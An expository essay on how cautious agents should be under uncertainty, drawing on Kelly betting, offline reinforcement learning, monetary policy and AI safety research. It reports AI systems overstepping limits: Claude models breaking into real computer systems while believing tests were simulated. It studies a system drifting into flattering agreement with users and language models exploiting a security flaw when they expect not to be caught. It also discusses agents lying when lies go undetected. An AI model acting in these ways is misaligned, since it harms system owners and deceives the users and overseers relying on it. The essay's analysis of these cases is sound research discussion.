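Agents sometimes follow a world model they have good reason to doubt. In several *KellyBench* runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its forecasts for promoted teams were implausible, but bet on them because its forecasting model had produced them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined similar cases outside betting, in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests they had been told were simulations. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real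 and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

### Separating poor stakes from poor forecasts

The betting studies mainly show that the agents forecast worse than the market. Some agents also overcommitted in ways that better forecasts wouldn't have prevented, such as staking everything on one match. But it isn't clear that language-model agents generally stake too much given the quality of their forecasts, and some of the best agents staked cautiously.

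The existing records could help answer this. Let r be an agent's profit or loss on a matchday as a share of its money, and suppose somebody replays the season with every stake multiplied by m. The logarithm of its wealth then changes over the season by

sum over matchdays of log(1 + m r)

This can't exceed m times the sum of r, because log(1 + x) is never greater than x. If the average of r is zero or negative, the agent would not have made money at any positive multiple of its stakes, so the problem was its choice of bets. If the average is positive but the agent still lost money, its stakes were too large. The table shows both cases, with each agent's wealth starting at 1.

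| Returns on two matchdays | Average return | Final wealth, original stakes | Final wealth, quarter stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50%, −40% | +5% | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| +40%, −50% | −5% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

One season involves too much luck to settle the question, so a better experiment would use simulated matches whose true probabilities the researchers know. One group of agents would receive those probabilities. If they still staked more than Kelly, poor forecasts couldn't be the reason. A second group would receive noisy estimates with a known standard error, for which the researchers can calculate the best fraction of Kelly. A third group would make its own forecasts from past results. If agents staked well in the first two groups but lost money in the third, the main problem would be forecasting, or a failure to recognise how unreliable their own forecasts are. Replaying the third group's bets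 with smaller stakes would show how much of the loss more caution could have avoided.

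## When does holding back cost more than going too far?

Caution helped in the hundred-option example because the agent had measured the one good option well and the hundred worthless ones badly. Suppose instead that its estimate of the good option, which is worth 1, has a standard error of 1, while its estimates of the other hundred, each worth 0, are almost exact.

| Adjustment to each estimate | Misses the good option, original example | Misses the good option, mirror image |
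|---|---|---|
| Subtract 3 standard errors | 0.3% | 98% |
| Subtract 2 standard errors | 13% | 84% |
| Subtract 1 standard error | 90% | 50% |
| None | nearly 100% | 16% |
| Add 1 standard error | nearly 100% | 2% |

An agent that subtracts three standard errors from its estimate takes the good option only if the original estimate is above 3, which happens only when it overestimates the option by more than 2. An agent that trusts its estimates needs only an estimate above 0.

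This comparison is slightly biased against caution because it assumes that the uncertain option is good. If the option is instead equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, the agent that trusts its estimates chooses wrongly 16 percent of the time, whichever it is, for an average regret of 0.16. The agent that subtracts three standard errors almost always rejects the option, even when it is good, so its average regret is 0.49. Because there is only one noisy estimate, the agent doesn't need to guard against picking an overestimated option from among many.

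### What makes caution expensive

Past data can make a default look safe when it is getting worse. Suppose a hospital's usual antibiotic cured 80 percent of patients in thousands of old records, but resistance has since cut this to 50 percent. A new drug cures somewhere between 55 and 85 percent. A pessimistic agent trained on the old records compares the new drug's lowest plausible rate, 55 percent, with just under 80 percent for the usual drug. It keeps the usual drug, even though that drug now cures only 50 percent. The penalty for having little data doesn't correct this mistake, because the agent has plenty of data on the usual drug from before resistance reduced its cure rate.

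Holding back also loses more than going too far when an agent can try something, learn from the result, and reverse it. Suppose a courier's usual route is on time half the days, and a new route is on time either 90 or 10 percent of the days. The courier has 100 days left, tries the new route for ten, and keeps it if it is on time on at least six of them. If the new route is bad, the courier loses about 4 on-time days. If it is good, the courier gains about 40. This advantage depends on being able to switch back. If the courier had to commit to the new route for all 100 days, the possible loss would also be 40 days, the same as the possible gain.

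Sometimes the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. An investor who puts a dollar into a start-up can lose the dollar, but might make a profit of 50. Investing has a positive expected profit if the chance of success is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent, so an investor who waits for strong evidence of success will pass up many good bets. If the chance of success is 5 percent, the investor should take the bet but keep it small, because the Kelly stake is only about 3 percent of wealth.

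### Why agents that can explore are optimistic

The standard rule for an agent that can experiment is to add a margin of error to each estimate and take the option with the highest total. If every estimate is within its margin of the truth, the best option's true value is at most its own total, and therefore at most the chosen option's total. That total exceeds the chosen option's true value by at most twice its margin, so the agent loses at most twice the margin of *the option it takes*. A pessimistic agent, as in offline learning, subtracts the margin instead, and loses at most twice the margin of *the best option*.

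When an agent can experiment, each try of an option narrows the margin of error for that option. If the margin is one over the square root of the number of tries, an optimistic agent can lose at most 0.2 per try on an option it has tried 100 times, and 0.02 after 10,000 tries. Summed over *N* tries of *k* options, these limits give an average loss of at most 4√(k/N) per try, once the agent has tried each option once. With ten options and 100,000 tries, that is 0.04.

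A pessimistic agent has no such guarantee, because it may never try the best option and so never narrow its margin. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) mentions a similar trap. A monopolist's sales fit several demand curves that predict the same demand at the price it charges. If it keeps that price, it can't learn from more sales data which curve is right.

Optimism needs enough remaining tries to make use of what the agent learns, and it needs mistakes that the agent can survive.

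### An agent that learns after deployment

Most offline methods assume that the agent stops learning once it has a policy. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, instead let the agent adapt to what it sees after deployment. They began with a 100-round two-armed bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms. The first arm paid out half the time. The dataset contained only that arm, so the agent started out knowing nothing about the second.

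Ni and colleagues trained a collection of models on this dataset. The models disagreed about ten times as much on the second arm as on the first. An agent with a large enough penalty for disagreement always chose the first arm, however good the second one was. An agent without a penalty learned to try the second arm briefly and then commit to whichever arm did better. It earned slightly less than the cautious agent when the second arm was worse, but much more when the second arm was better.

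Their full method, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), extends this idea to simulated robots:

1. Train 100 world models on the dataset.
2. Pick one model at random and use it to imagine what happens as the agent continues from a recorded situation.
3. Stop when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset.
4. Train a policy with a memory on the real and imagined experience, and repeat from instruction 2 with the updated policy.

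The policy isn't given the identity of the model producing its experience, so it learns to adjust to what it observes. It can then do the same in the real environment.

Removing the penalty brings back the problem of overestimation. Many methods imagine only a few steps and then add an estimate of all later rewards, which is often too high. NEUBAY imagines much longer runs, often between 64 and 512 steps, so this estimate counts for less. If each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, the estimate keeps 95 percent of its weight after 5 steps but only 8 percent after 256. With a stricter limit on disagreement, which stops the runs sooner and so seems more cautious, the average score on one benchmark fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the agents' value estimates were far too high.

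Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from four benchmarks. The table compares its average scores with those of the best cautious method on each benchmark. For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison covers only methods that learn a world model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (simulated walking and running) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (the same robots, narrower data) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
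| Adroit (handling objects) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (finding a way through a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY's results depended heavily on the data. It had a lower average on all four, but it set a new best score on 7 datasets, with a statistically significant improvement on 3 of them.

| Kind of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
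| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

This pattern is consistent with the bandit case. If the recorded behaviour is poor, an agent that stays close to it misses a lot of possible improvement. If the data come from a fairly good policy and cover little else, the agent has less to gain by departing from that policy and less information about which alternatives are better.

A more direct test added penalties of different sizes to NEUBAY itself. On D4RL locomotion, small penalties made almost no difference, while the largest lowered the average score from 80.1 to 57.4. Heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets, but on one narrow dataset a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The test somewhat favours going without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for that version. They also tuned NEUBAY in the true environment,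 which is common in this field but impossible for a real offline agent.

### Caution before further training

Language models are often trained first on a fixed set of human preferences and then against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cautious first stage made the second less safe. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on preference data with three strengths of penalty for departing from the original model. They then trained each version further against three small reward models and measured its true performance by its accuracy on school mathematics problems.

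The measure of damage adds up the periods in which the reward models' score exceeded the true score, with each taken relative to its starting level. It was 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest.

Three levels are too few to establish a trend. If the penalty had no effect, the three results would still come out in rising order one time in six, so the reported significance level below 5 percent can't be right. The strength of the penalty in the second stage also depended on the first-stage setting, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early caution.

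The proposed explanation is doubtful too. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that caution makes a model's answers less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data. But the models' predictions were almost equally varied at all three levels of caution, and the most cautious model's answers were closest to that data. The experiment gives a reason to test whether early caution carries over to later training, but it is weak evidence that such caution does harm.

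### Stakes limited by impossible losses

A Kelly bettor can stake too little if the world model includes losses that can't happen. Hsieh and colleagues prove that the Kelly stake, as a fraction of wealth, can never exceed one divided by the largest possible loss per dollar staked, however unlikely that loss is. If a bet nearly always wins a dollar per dollar staked but has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 100 dollars, the Kelly stake is below 1 percent of wealth. If the model assumes normally distributed returns, losses of any size are possible, so the Kelly stake is zero however good the average return is.

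Hsieh and colleagues compare this with a bettor who relies only on past results. If the chance of a loss is 1 in 10,000, a record of 50 bets will contain no losses 99.5 percent of the time, and a bettor who sees no losses will stake everything. The researchers consider this larger stake closer to common sense. But if the loss can happen, the small stake still gives the fastest long-run growth, and the bettor who staked everything could end up owing 99 times their original wealth.

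The case for a larger stake is much better when the feared loss is impossible. Someone who buys shares without borrowing can't lose more than the purchase price. An investor who assumed that returns were normally distributed would stay out of the market because of larger losses that can't happen. Correcting the distribution solves this problem and is safer than ignoring rare losses altogether.

Relying on past results alone can also produce a stake that is far too large. Hsieh and colleagues calculated a stake of 82 percent of wealth from 110,000 price changes in Apple shares during part of one day in 2015. Based on their figures, the standard error of the average return is about 26 times the average. Even if the true edge equalled the estimate, the earlier formula would recommend only about 0.15 percent of a Kelly stake.

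### The argument over monetary policy

Economists have debated these questions for decades. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied a policymaker who is unsure how strongly an action will work. Let *x* be how far inflation will miss its target if the central bank does nothing, and *r* the change in the interest rate. Each point of *r* corrects the miss by an uncertain amount with average *m* and standard deviation *s*. The expected squared miss is

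(x − mr)² + s²r²

The second term grows with the size of the action. The best response is therefore weaker than the full-strength response, *x*/*m*, by the factor

1/(1 + ν²), where ν = s/m

The same formula gives the best fraction of the Kelly bet. If the standard deviation of the effect is half its average, the bank should act at 80 percent strength. The formula doesn't apply to the committee described at the beginning, which was unsure only about where to aim.

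The reduction may be small in practice. Estrella and Mishkin estimated it at 2.5 percent in a 1999 study, according to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026). Two other studies from that period also found little effect, though one with a less restricted model found that uncertainty could explain much of the Federal Reserve's gradualism. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, popularized Brainard's idea among central bankers. Vansteenberghe quotes his later verdict: "There is no Brainard conservatism theorem. Yet I still believe what I wrote".

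Uncertainty can also justify a stronger response. Suppose inflation is 2 points above a central bank's target, and raising interest rates by *r* points lowers inflation by exactly *r* points. An uncertain share of the remaining gap, 0.5 on average, carries over to the next year. Harm is the sum of the squared gaps in both years plus the square of the rate rise. If the bank knows the share is exactly 0.5, the best rise is 1.11 points. If the share has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best rise is 1.20 points. A larger rise makes next year's inflation more predictable because the uncertain share applies to a smaller gap.

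Söderström's *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002) found this effect in a dynamic model of the economy, but uncertainty about the other parameters made the best response weaker. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces the result to work by Roger Craine in 1979. For the euro area, *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024) also concludes that high uncertainty about wages, profits and prices calls for raising interest rates earlier.

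Caution can also fail because other people anticipate it. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) adds the public's expectations to Brainard's model. Suppose a shock would push inflation 1 point below target, and a 1-point cut in the interest rate would on average offset it. The table shows what the paper's equations imply for three levels of caution.

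| Strength of response | Cut if the shock is a surprise | Inflation below target | Cut if people foresee the shock | Inflation below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

If people foresee the shock, they also foresee that a cautious bank won't fully offset it, so they expect lower inflation. This pushes inflation down further, and the bank ends up cutting by the full point anyway, with inflation still below target. Caution then gains nothing, because the bank still takes the uncertain action it wanted to avoid.

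Dupraz and colleagues still recommend a weaker response to surprises. They suggest appointing a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than the public does, or having the central bank commit in advance to offsetting foreseeable shocks. Their model assumes that the public knows the true effect of interest rates while the bank doesn't, which makes the public unusually good at predicting the results of caution.

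Delay can also do lasting damage. Dupraz and colleagues cite a 2019 model in which unemployed workers lose skills, so a slow response can lead to a slump that the economy recovers from slowly or not at all. Because interest rates have a lower limit, a central bank that waits too long may also be unable to cut them far enough, whereas it can raise them again if it cuts too much. Vansteenberghe notes that the European Central Bank's 2021 strategy calls for a more forceful or more persistent response when rates are near this limit.

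A central bank may also learn from acting. In Volker Wieland's 2000 model, the best policy raises interest rates further as soon as inflation rises, partly to learn how well rate increases work. Later studies found that the gains from such experiments were small. A central bank gets new data whether or not it experiments, unlike the agent in the bandit, which learns about the second arm only by choosing it.

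Acting less strongly than the estimates suggest can still mean doing much more than the default. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) compares a rule that takes its estimates at face value with one that averages over their uncertainty. In one analysis, averaging led to a smoother and more moderate path for interest rates, but both rules implied substantially tighter policy than the central bank had followed. But those paths would have required large surprises for several periods in a row, and people would probably have begun to expect them.

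## Does an agent that already averages over its uncertainty need extra caution?

Suppose an agent gives every world model it considers a weight and picks the policy with the best weighted average. If w(M) is the posterior probability of world model M, and V(π, M) is the value of policy π when M is true, the agent maximises

Σ w(M) V(π, M)

Bayesians object to any caution beyond this. The average already includes every way the agent might be wrong, weighted by its probability, and every disaster, weighted by its severity. It also includes the benefit of learning, so an agent that plans ahead will experiment when the expected benefit outweighs the expected loss, as NEUBAY did with the second arm of the bandit. By definition, no other policy has a higher average. A more cautious agent counts the same doubt twice, so if the posterior is right, it can only do worse on average.

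### Counting the same doubt twice

Bets show this exactly. Let *m* be the probability that the market's odds imply and *p* the bettor's own probability. The Kelly stake is then

(p − m)/(1 − m)

Morse showed that staking a fraction λ of the full Kelly bet is the same as staking full Kelly on λp + (1 − λ)m, a weighted average of the bettor's probability p and the probability m implied by the odds. At fixed odds, the full Kelly stake is proportional to p − m. Replacing p with the average changes this difference to λ(p − m), so the stake is λ times the original. At even money, a bettor who believes the chance of winning is 60 percent and stakes half Kelly bets 10 percent of wealth, which is also the full Kelly stake for a 55 percent chance.

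Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, explain when this averaging is the right Bayesian response. If the bettor's estimate rests on *t* past trials and the market's price on *t*′ others, the bettor should give their own estimate a weight of t/(t + t′). Half Kelly therefore suits a bettor who thinks the market knows about as much as they do. If this bettor has already moved from 60 to 55 percent after seeing the odds and then also halves the stake, the resulting stake of 5 percent would be right only if the market had seen three times as many trials as the bettor.

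The market may well deserve that much weight. In ProbabilitySports, an online forecasting contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues mention, the average of all the forecasts beat 99.7 percent of the participants. But this is a reason to change the probability, and full Kelly is again the best stake for growth once the agent uses the new one.

The growth lost by correcting for the same uncertainty twice follows from the model in *The Axiomatic Trader*. True edges vary around zero with standard deviation *s*, and estimates of them have errors with standard deviation τ. As before, the best fraction of Kelly on a raw estimate equals the Bayesian shrinkage factor, which here is f = s²/(s² + τ²). A bettor who shrinks the estimate and then also applies the fraction stakes f² of the raw Kelly stake. The table shows growth as a share of the best achievable.

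| Best fraction f | Shrinking once | Shrinking twice | Not shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 36% | −1,500% |

The Bayesian is right that shrinking an estimate twice is a mistake, but it always loses less than not shrinking it at all. A bettor who doesn't know whether a forecaster has already shrunk an estimate therefore has some reason to shrink it.

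### Unbiased estimates and calibrated ones

In the comments on *Never Go Full Kelly*, a reader called Abram raises the Bayesian objection. The post's author replies that he and Abram are computing different averages. Only the author's average, which covers all the estimates a bettor might have made, favours staking less than full Kelly. Abram's takes the estimate as given, like the interest-rate committee's.

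Suppose every match has a 60 percent chance of a home win, the odds are even, and a bettor's estimates are 50 percent half the time and 70 percent the other half. These estimates are unbiased. Using full Kelly, the bettor stakes nothing on half the matches and 40 percent of their wealth on each of the rest, and slowly loses money. But the estimates are not *calibrated*, because home teams win only 60 percent of the matches to which the bettor gives 70 percent. A calibrated bettor who couldn't tell the matches apart would estimate 60 percent every time, and would not need to bet less than full Kelly.

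The post's author says he assumes calibrated probabilities throughout. That assumption can't hold for the average he computes, because estimates that scatter evenly around the truth are calibrated only if they are perfect. He also argues that an estimate that is too high costs more than one that is too low. But *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) shows that, for small edges at even money, the two errors cost the same until the estimate is so low that the bettor stops betting.

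A bettor who learns the odds while betting needs no extra caution either. In *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, Browne and Whitt (1996) prove that, for a simple repeated bet with unknown odds, the best stake is a linear function of the posterior average and doesn't depend on the posterior's spread.

In the simulations from *Why fractional Kelly?*, moderate uncertainty left the average chance of winning at about 70 percent, so the small drop in the best stake was probably noise from simulating only 100 bettors with 100 bets each. Only an extreme standard deviation of 50 points lowered the stake much. The post's footnote suggests this happened because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, so the simulation has to cut off more high values than low ones. If it sets impossible values to 0 or 100 percent, the average falls to about 63 percent, for which the Kelly stake is 27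 percent.

Lopsided doubt is different because it shifts the average. In *Underbetting the Market*, Grant and Johnstone took 1,182 months of American stock returns and separated out the worst 30 (2.5 percent). They asked how much of their wealth investors seeking maximum growth should hold in stocks if such months were more common.

| Chance of a very bad month | Best share of wealth in stocks |
|---|---|
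| 2.5% (as in the past) | 221% |
| 3% | 201% |
| 4.5% | 98% |
| 6% | 25% |

An investor who really thinks the chance is 6 percent is betting the full Kelly amount for that belief, although the authors describe the smaller holdings as underbetting. As the chance rises from 3 to 6 percent, the expected monthly return above treasury bills falls from 0.58 to 0.10 percent, and this drop accounts for most of the reduction in holdings. Ordinary averaging can therefore make an agent very cautious, provided the agent has thought of what might go wrong.

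### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The objection assumes that the posterior is right. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents whose hypotheses are all false. In one model, an AI system either agrees with a mistaken user or honestly corrects them, then sees whether the user approves. Under every hypothesis the system considers, the approval rates for agreeing and for correcting add up to 100 percent.

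Suppose users in fact approve of 90 percent of honest answers and 60 percent of agreeable ones. A system that always agrees sees 60 percent approval and infers that honesty would get 40 percent, so it keeps agreeing, and more data make it more certain. A system that starts out honest sees 90 percent approval, infers that agreeing would get 10 percent, and stays honest. The system settles on agreeing if more than 80 percent of its experience comes from agreeing. If both true rates are below 50 percent, it never settles, because the results of either behavior make the other look better.

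Looking ahead doesn't help the system, because it believes it has already learned everything about honesty from its record of agreeing, and so expects to gain nothing from an experiment. Planning for the worst plausible model doesn't help either, because after enough agreeable answers the only plausible model left is one in which agreeing is the better choice. The system would need a hypothesis in which the two rates are independent, or enough forced trials of honesty to shift its estimate.

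In another of their models, an agent can exploit a security flaw, gaining 100 if nobody notices and losing 100 if it is caught. Acting honestly gains 10, so exploiting the flaw has the higher expected value only if the chance of being caught is below 45 percent. Suppose the true chance is 80 percent but the agent considers only chances up to 10 percent. Its best-fitting estimate is then 10 percent, which gives the exploit an expected value of 80, when the true value is −60. The exploit looks better than acting honestly even under the worst model in the agent's set.

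Xu and colleagues tested this with six language models, using system prompts to impose the beliefs. Each model played 50 rounds and could see its last ten results.

| Chances of being caught that the prompt allowed | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Nearly always exploited the flaw, even when almost certain to be caught |
| 10% to 60% | Exploited it less as the true risk rose, but often continued above 45% |
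| 90% or more | Almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk |

The bottom row is reassuring for a dishonest act, but the same belief about a useful risk would be a harmful case of undercommitting. The results are also weaker than they look, because the researchers told the models what to believe. The models may just have followed instructions, and the tests don't show that language models form such narrow beliefs on their own.

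### Wrong priors and small ensembles

A prior can also be wrong without excluding the truth. Suppose the bettor in *The Axiomatic Trader* misjudges *s*, the spread of true edges, by a factor of two. The table shows how much growth the bettor loses, as a share of the best achievable growth.

| True spread of edges, relative to the error | Lost if the prior is twice as wide | Lost if the prior is half as wide |
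|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 225% | 50% |
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 3% | 14% |

A bettor who is unsure of the prior has good reason to favour a narrow one when the estimates are noisy. But if the estimates are precise, a prior that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide, because it makes the bettor ignore good evidence.

Most agents also can't compute their posterior exactly, so they approximate it, often with an ensemble of learned models. Suppose an action gains 1, except under a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 1 percent, where it loses 200. The average is about −1, so the agent should refuse. But if it draws 100 models at random from its posterior, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them includes the disaster, and the agent will then take the action. A penalty for disagreement between the models wouldn't help, because they would all agree. The agent can also miss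 a good opportunity if an action usually loses a little but has a rare, large gain that none of the models includes. Learned models that share training data and methods may be less varied than random draws, which would make either mistake more likely.

The Bayesian reply is to repair the posterior. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a bettor who adds the hypothesis that the market is right, with a starting weight of one half. This is equivalent to setting aside half the money and betting full Kelly with the other half, so the bettor can never lose more than half. If the bettor's own forecasts are good, final wealth is still at least half of what full Kelly would have produced, whereas a permanent half-Kelly rule earns far less over time. After 1,000 even-money bets with 600 wins, the bettor with the extra hypothesis has about 80 times as much as the half-Kelly bettor.

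This is a strong answer in betting, where "the market is right" is easy to state and not betting is safe. It is less useful for an agent whose designers can't say what its hypotheses leave out.

### Acting on the worst plausible model and asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent for that situation. It selects world models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a person. It randomly samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and defers if the mentor's value under these models exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is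 zero.

Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a computer could recognise within certain limits. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world model μ. Consider a twin model that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The factor c_E is the ratio of the twin's prior probability to μ's, so c_E w(μ) is the twin's prior probability. Until E happens, both models fit the data equally well, so evidence can't rule out one without the other. As long as the agent keeps the twin among its models, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent will do something else or defer. The twin can drop out only if unlucky data lower its probability to 1 − β, and the chance of this ever happening is at most the fraction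 in the formula.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If the twin has a prior probability of 1 in 100,000, a 99 percent guarantee needs a β of 99.99999 percent. Letting the mentor act first lowers the required β, because the resulting data raise the probability of both the true model and the twin. If both become 50 times as probable, a β of 99.9995 percent is enough.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. They give no limit on how long this takes, and the agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models. Both the true world model and the mentor's policy must be among the agent's hypotheses, so the theorem doesn't solve misspecification, although those hypotheses can in principle include every computable world. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic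 medical agent would probably never be the first to use a new kind of treatment, however promising.

A Bayesian would say that the agent gives the twin far too much weight. Suppose the usual action earns 0.8 per step, and a new one earns 0.9, or nothing if the twin is right. If the agent assigns the twin a probability of 1 in 100,000, the new action earns 0.89999 on average. By the agent's own beliefs, the expected loss from refusing the new action is more than 10,000 times that from accepting it.

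This reply is correct about the reward that the agent receives. But Cohen and Hutter start from the premise that designers can't list every bad outcome, so the reward may stay high after something terrible has happened. Even an agent with a perfect posterior over world models would then maximise the wrong objective. A Bayesian agent could also be uncertain about the true objective, but someone would have to supply hypotheses about harms that nobody had managed to describe. The case for extra caution is strongest when the reward is a flawed proxy in this way, which is the same problem that quantilizers address.

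In a later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes a version for agents that learn by training. An adversary builds a world model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while still fitting the data almost as well as the best model. The agent then trains inside that model. If every lie in the data brought a penalty, the adversary can choose a model in which every lie brings one, including lies that nobody would detect.

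Suppose an undetectable lie has a payoff of 1 if only detected lies are penalized, and -10 if all lies are. An agent that averages over these two models will lie if it gives the harsher one a probability of 5 percent, but not if the probability is 50 percent. The pessimistic agent refuses to lie in both cases, provided that the harsher model fits well enough for the adversary to choose it. The Bayesian can answer that designers who want an honest agent should increase the penalty for lying, but that works only if the agent believes the penalty also applies to undetected lies.

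Cohen accepts that an agent can't act if the adversary finds a plausible disaster behind every action. He suggests that the agent be pessimistic about a few questions, such as whether a statement is a lie, and neutral about everything else. He also argues that an agent that does too little fails gracefully. That is true only if its default action is safe, which it wouldn't be for an agent that kept prescribing the failing antibiotic from the last section. The post offers arguments but no experiments.

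### Disliking unknown odds

Caution can also be a preference. The urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who used such examples in 1961 to show that many people dislike bets with unknown odds. Given a choice between winning a dollar if a drawn ball is red and winning a dollar if it is blue, they choose red. If the choice is between "red or green" and "blue or green", they choose "blue or green". No single set of probabilities explains both choices, because the first implies that they expect fewer than 30 blue balls and the second implies that they expect more than 30.

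Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that such *ambiguity aversion* can follow from a consistent set of axioms. Their decision-maker considers a set of possible probabilities and values each bet at its lowest expected value. If the number of blue balls could be anywhere from 15 to 45, red is worth 33 cents and blue 17, while "red or green" is worth 50 cents and "blue or green" 67, so the decision-maker makes both of the usual choices. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses the same rule, and its posterior determines the set.

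The economist Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that a coin removes the ambiguity. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between blue and green has exactly a one-third chance of winning, however many blue balls there are. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, this plan is accordingly worth 33 cents. But if the coin picks blue and the agent then applies the rule again, the bet is worth only 17 cents, and the agent would pay up to 16 cents to swap it for a bet on red. The agent could avoid paying to swap by committing to the plan in advance.

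Neither argument shows that ambiguity aversion improves average results. People who want the best average result have no reason to build it into an agent. But if the people who would bear the losses dislike unknown odds, an agent acting for them has a reason to be cautious even when its posterior is right, just as a financial adviser takes account of a client's dislike of risk.

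## How should the degree of caution be set?

An agent with good reason to be cautious still needs to know how cautious to be. Bettors, offline learners, robust planners and quantilizers each have a setting that controls this.

| Setting | Full strength | Full caution | What the agent must know | If it is too bold | If it is too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly fraction k | k = 1 | k = 0, no bet | How large its estimation error is compared with the edge | Growth falls and can become negative, without limit | Loses at most the growth on offer |
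| Pessimism level α | α = 0 | α = 1 | A margin of error for each option | May take a bad option that it overestimates | May reject a good option that it has measured badly |
| Size of the uncertainty set | One model, the best estimate | Every possible model | Which models are plausible, and how their errors are related | The set may leave out the truth, so the guarantee fails | Plans for worlds that can't exist |
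| Quantilizer's q | q close to 0 | q = 1, imitation | How much harm the base distribution does, or how wrong the proxy is | Hidden harm can grow in proportion to 1/q | Gives up some of the proxy score |

At full caution, the bettor and the quantilizer return to their defaults, but an offline agent with α = 1 can still depart from past behaviour if it has enough data on something better.

### From the size of the error

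The best Kelly fraction depends on how much true edges vary and how large the estimation errors are. An investor may know neither, but *The Axiomatic Trader* derives an upper limit from easier quantities. It measures an edge as the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. If the investor fitted d parameters to n independent periods of data, the error variance is at least d/n. If true edges have a standard deviation of at most ρ, the best fraction is then at most

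1/(1 + d/(nρ²))

With 100 months of data and a ρ of 0.2 per month, the largest justified stake is 80 percent of the Kelly stake for a strategy with one fitted parameter, 50 percent with four, and 25 percent with twelve.

An investor with many similar strategies can also estimate the right amount of shrinkage from the strategies themselves. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) describes the James–Stein formula, which for m strategies keeps this share of each estimate:

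1 − (m − 2) × error variance / sum of the squared estimates

Suppose there are 12 strategies, each with an error variance of 0.01. If the squared estimates add up to 0.2, the investor keeps half of each estimate. If they add up to 0.1 or less, the investor keeps nothing, because noise alone would produce a sum of about 0.12. To use the formula, the investor doesn't have to guess the spread of true edges but does have to know the error variance.

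### From a confidence level

A robust planner can start from how often its guarantee should hold. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, study an agent that values each action at a chosen quantile of its posterior. They prove that, in an environment with S states, an agent can be sure of a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − a if it uses the quantile

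1 − (1 − a)^(1/S)

For a 90 percent guarantee with 16 states, this is 0.0066. If the posterior is roughly normal, the agent values each action about 2.5 standard deviations below the action's posterior mean, compared with 1.3 with only one state.

This can be far more cautious than intended. Suppose a plan passes through each of the 16 states once, and the agent's errors about them are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent lowers the plan's value by about 40, although 5 would be enough for 90 percent confidence. Guo and colleagues describe the same problem with fixed uncertainty sets. They add that requiring more confidence doesn't necessarily make the agent more cautious, because the result also depends on how its designers construct the set.

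### From a limit on harm

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most C/q, where C is the base distribution's expected hidden cost. To keep this bound within a limit L, q must be at least C/L. In the share-trading example, human traders had an expected hidden cost of 1, so owners who accept a hidden cost of up to 20 can set q to 0.05, which gives an average profit of 97.5. If the human traders' expected hidden cost is really 3, the bound at that q rises to 60. If the owners' limit is below the human traders' own expected hidden cost, no value of q meets it, because even imitating the traders (q = 1) exceeds it.

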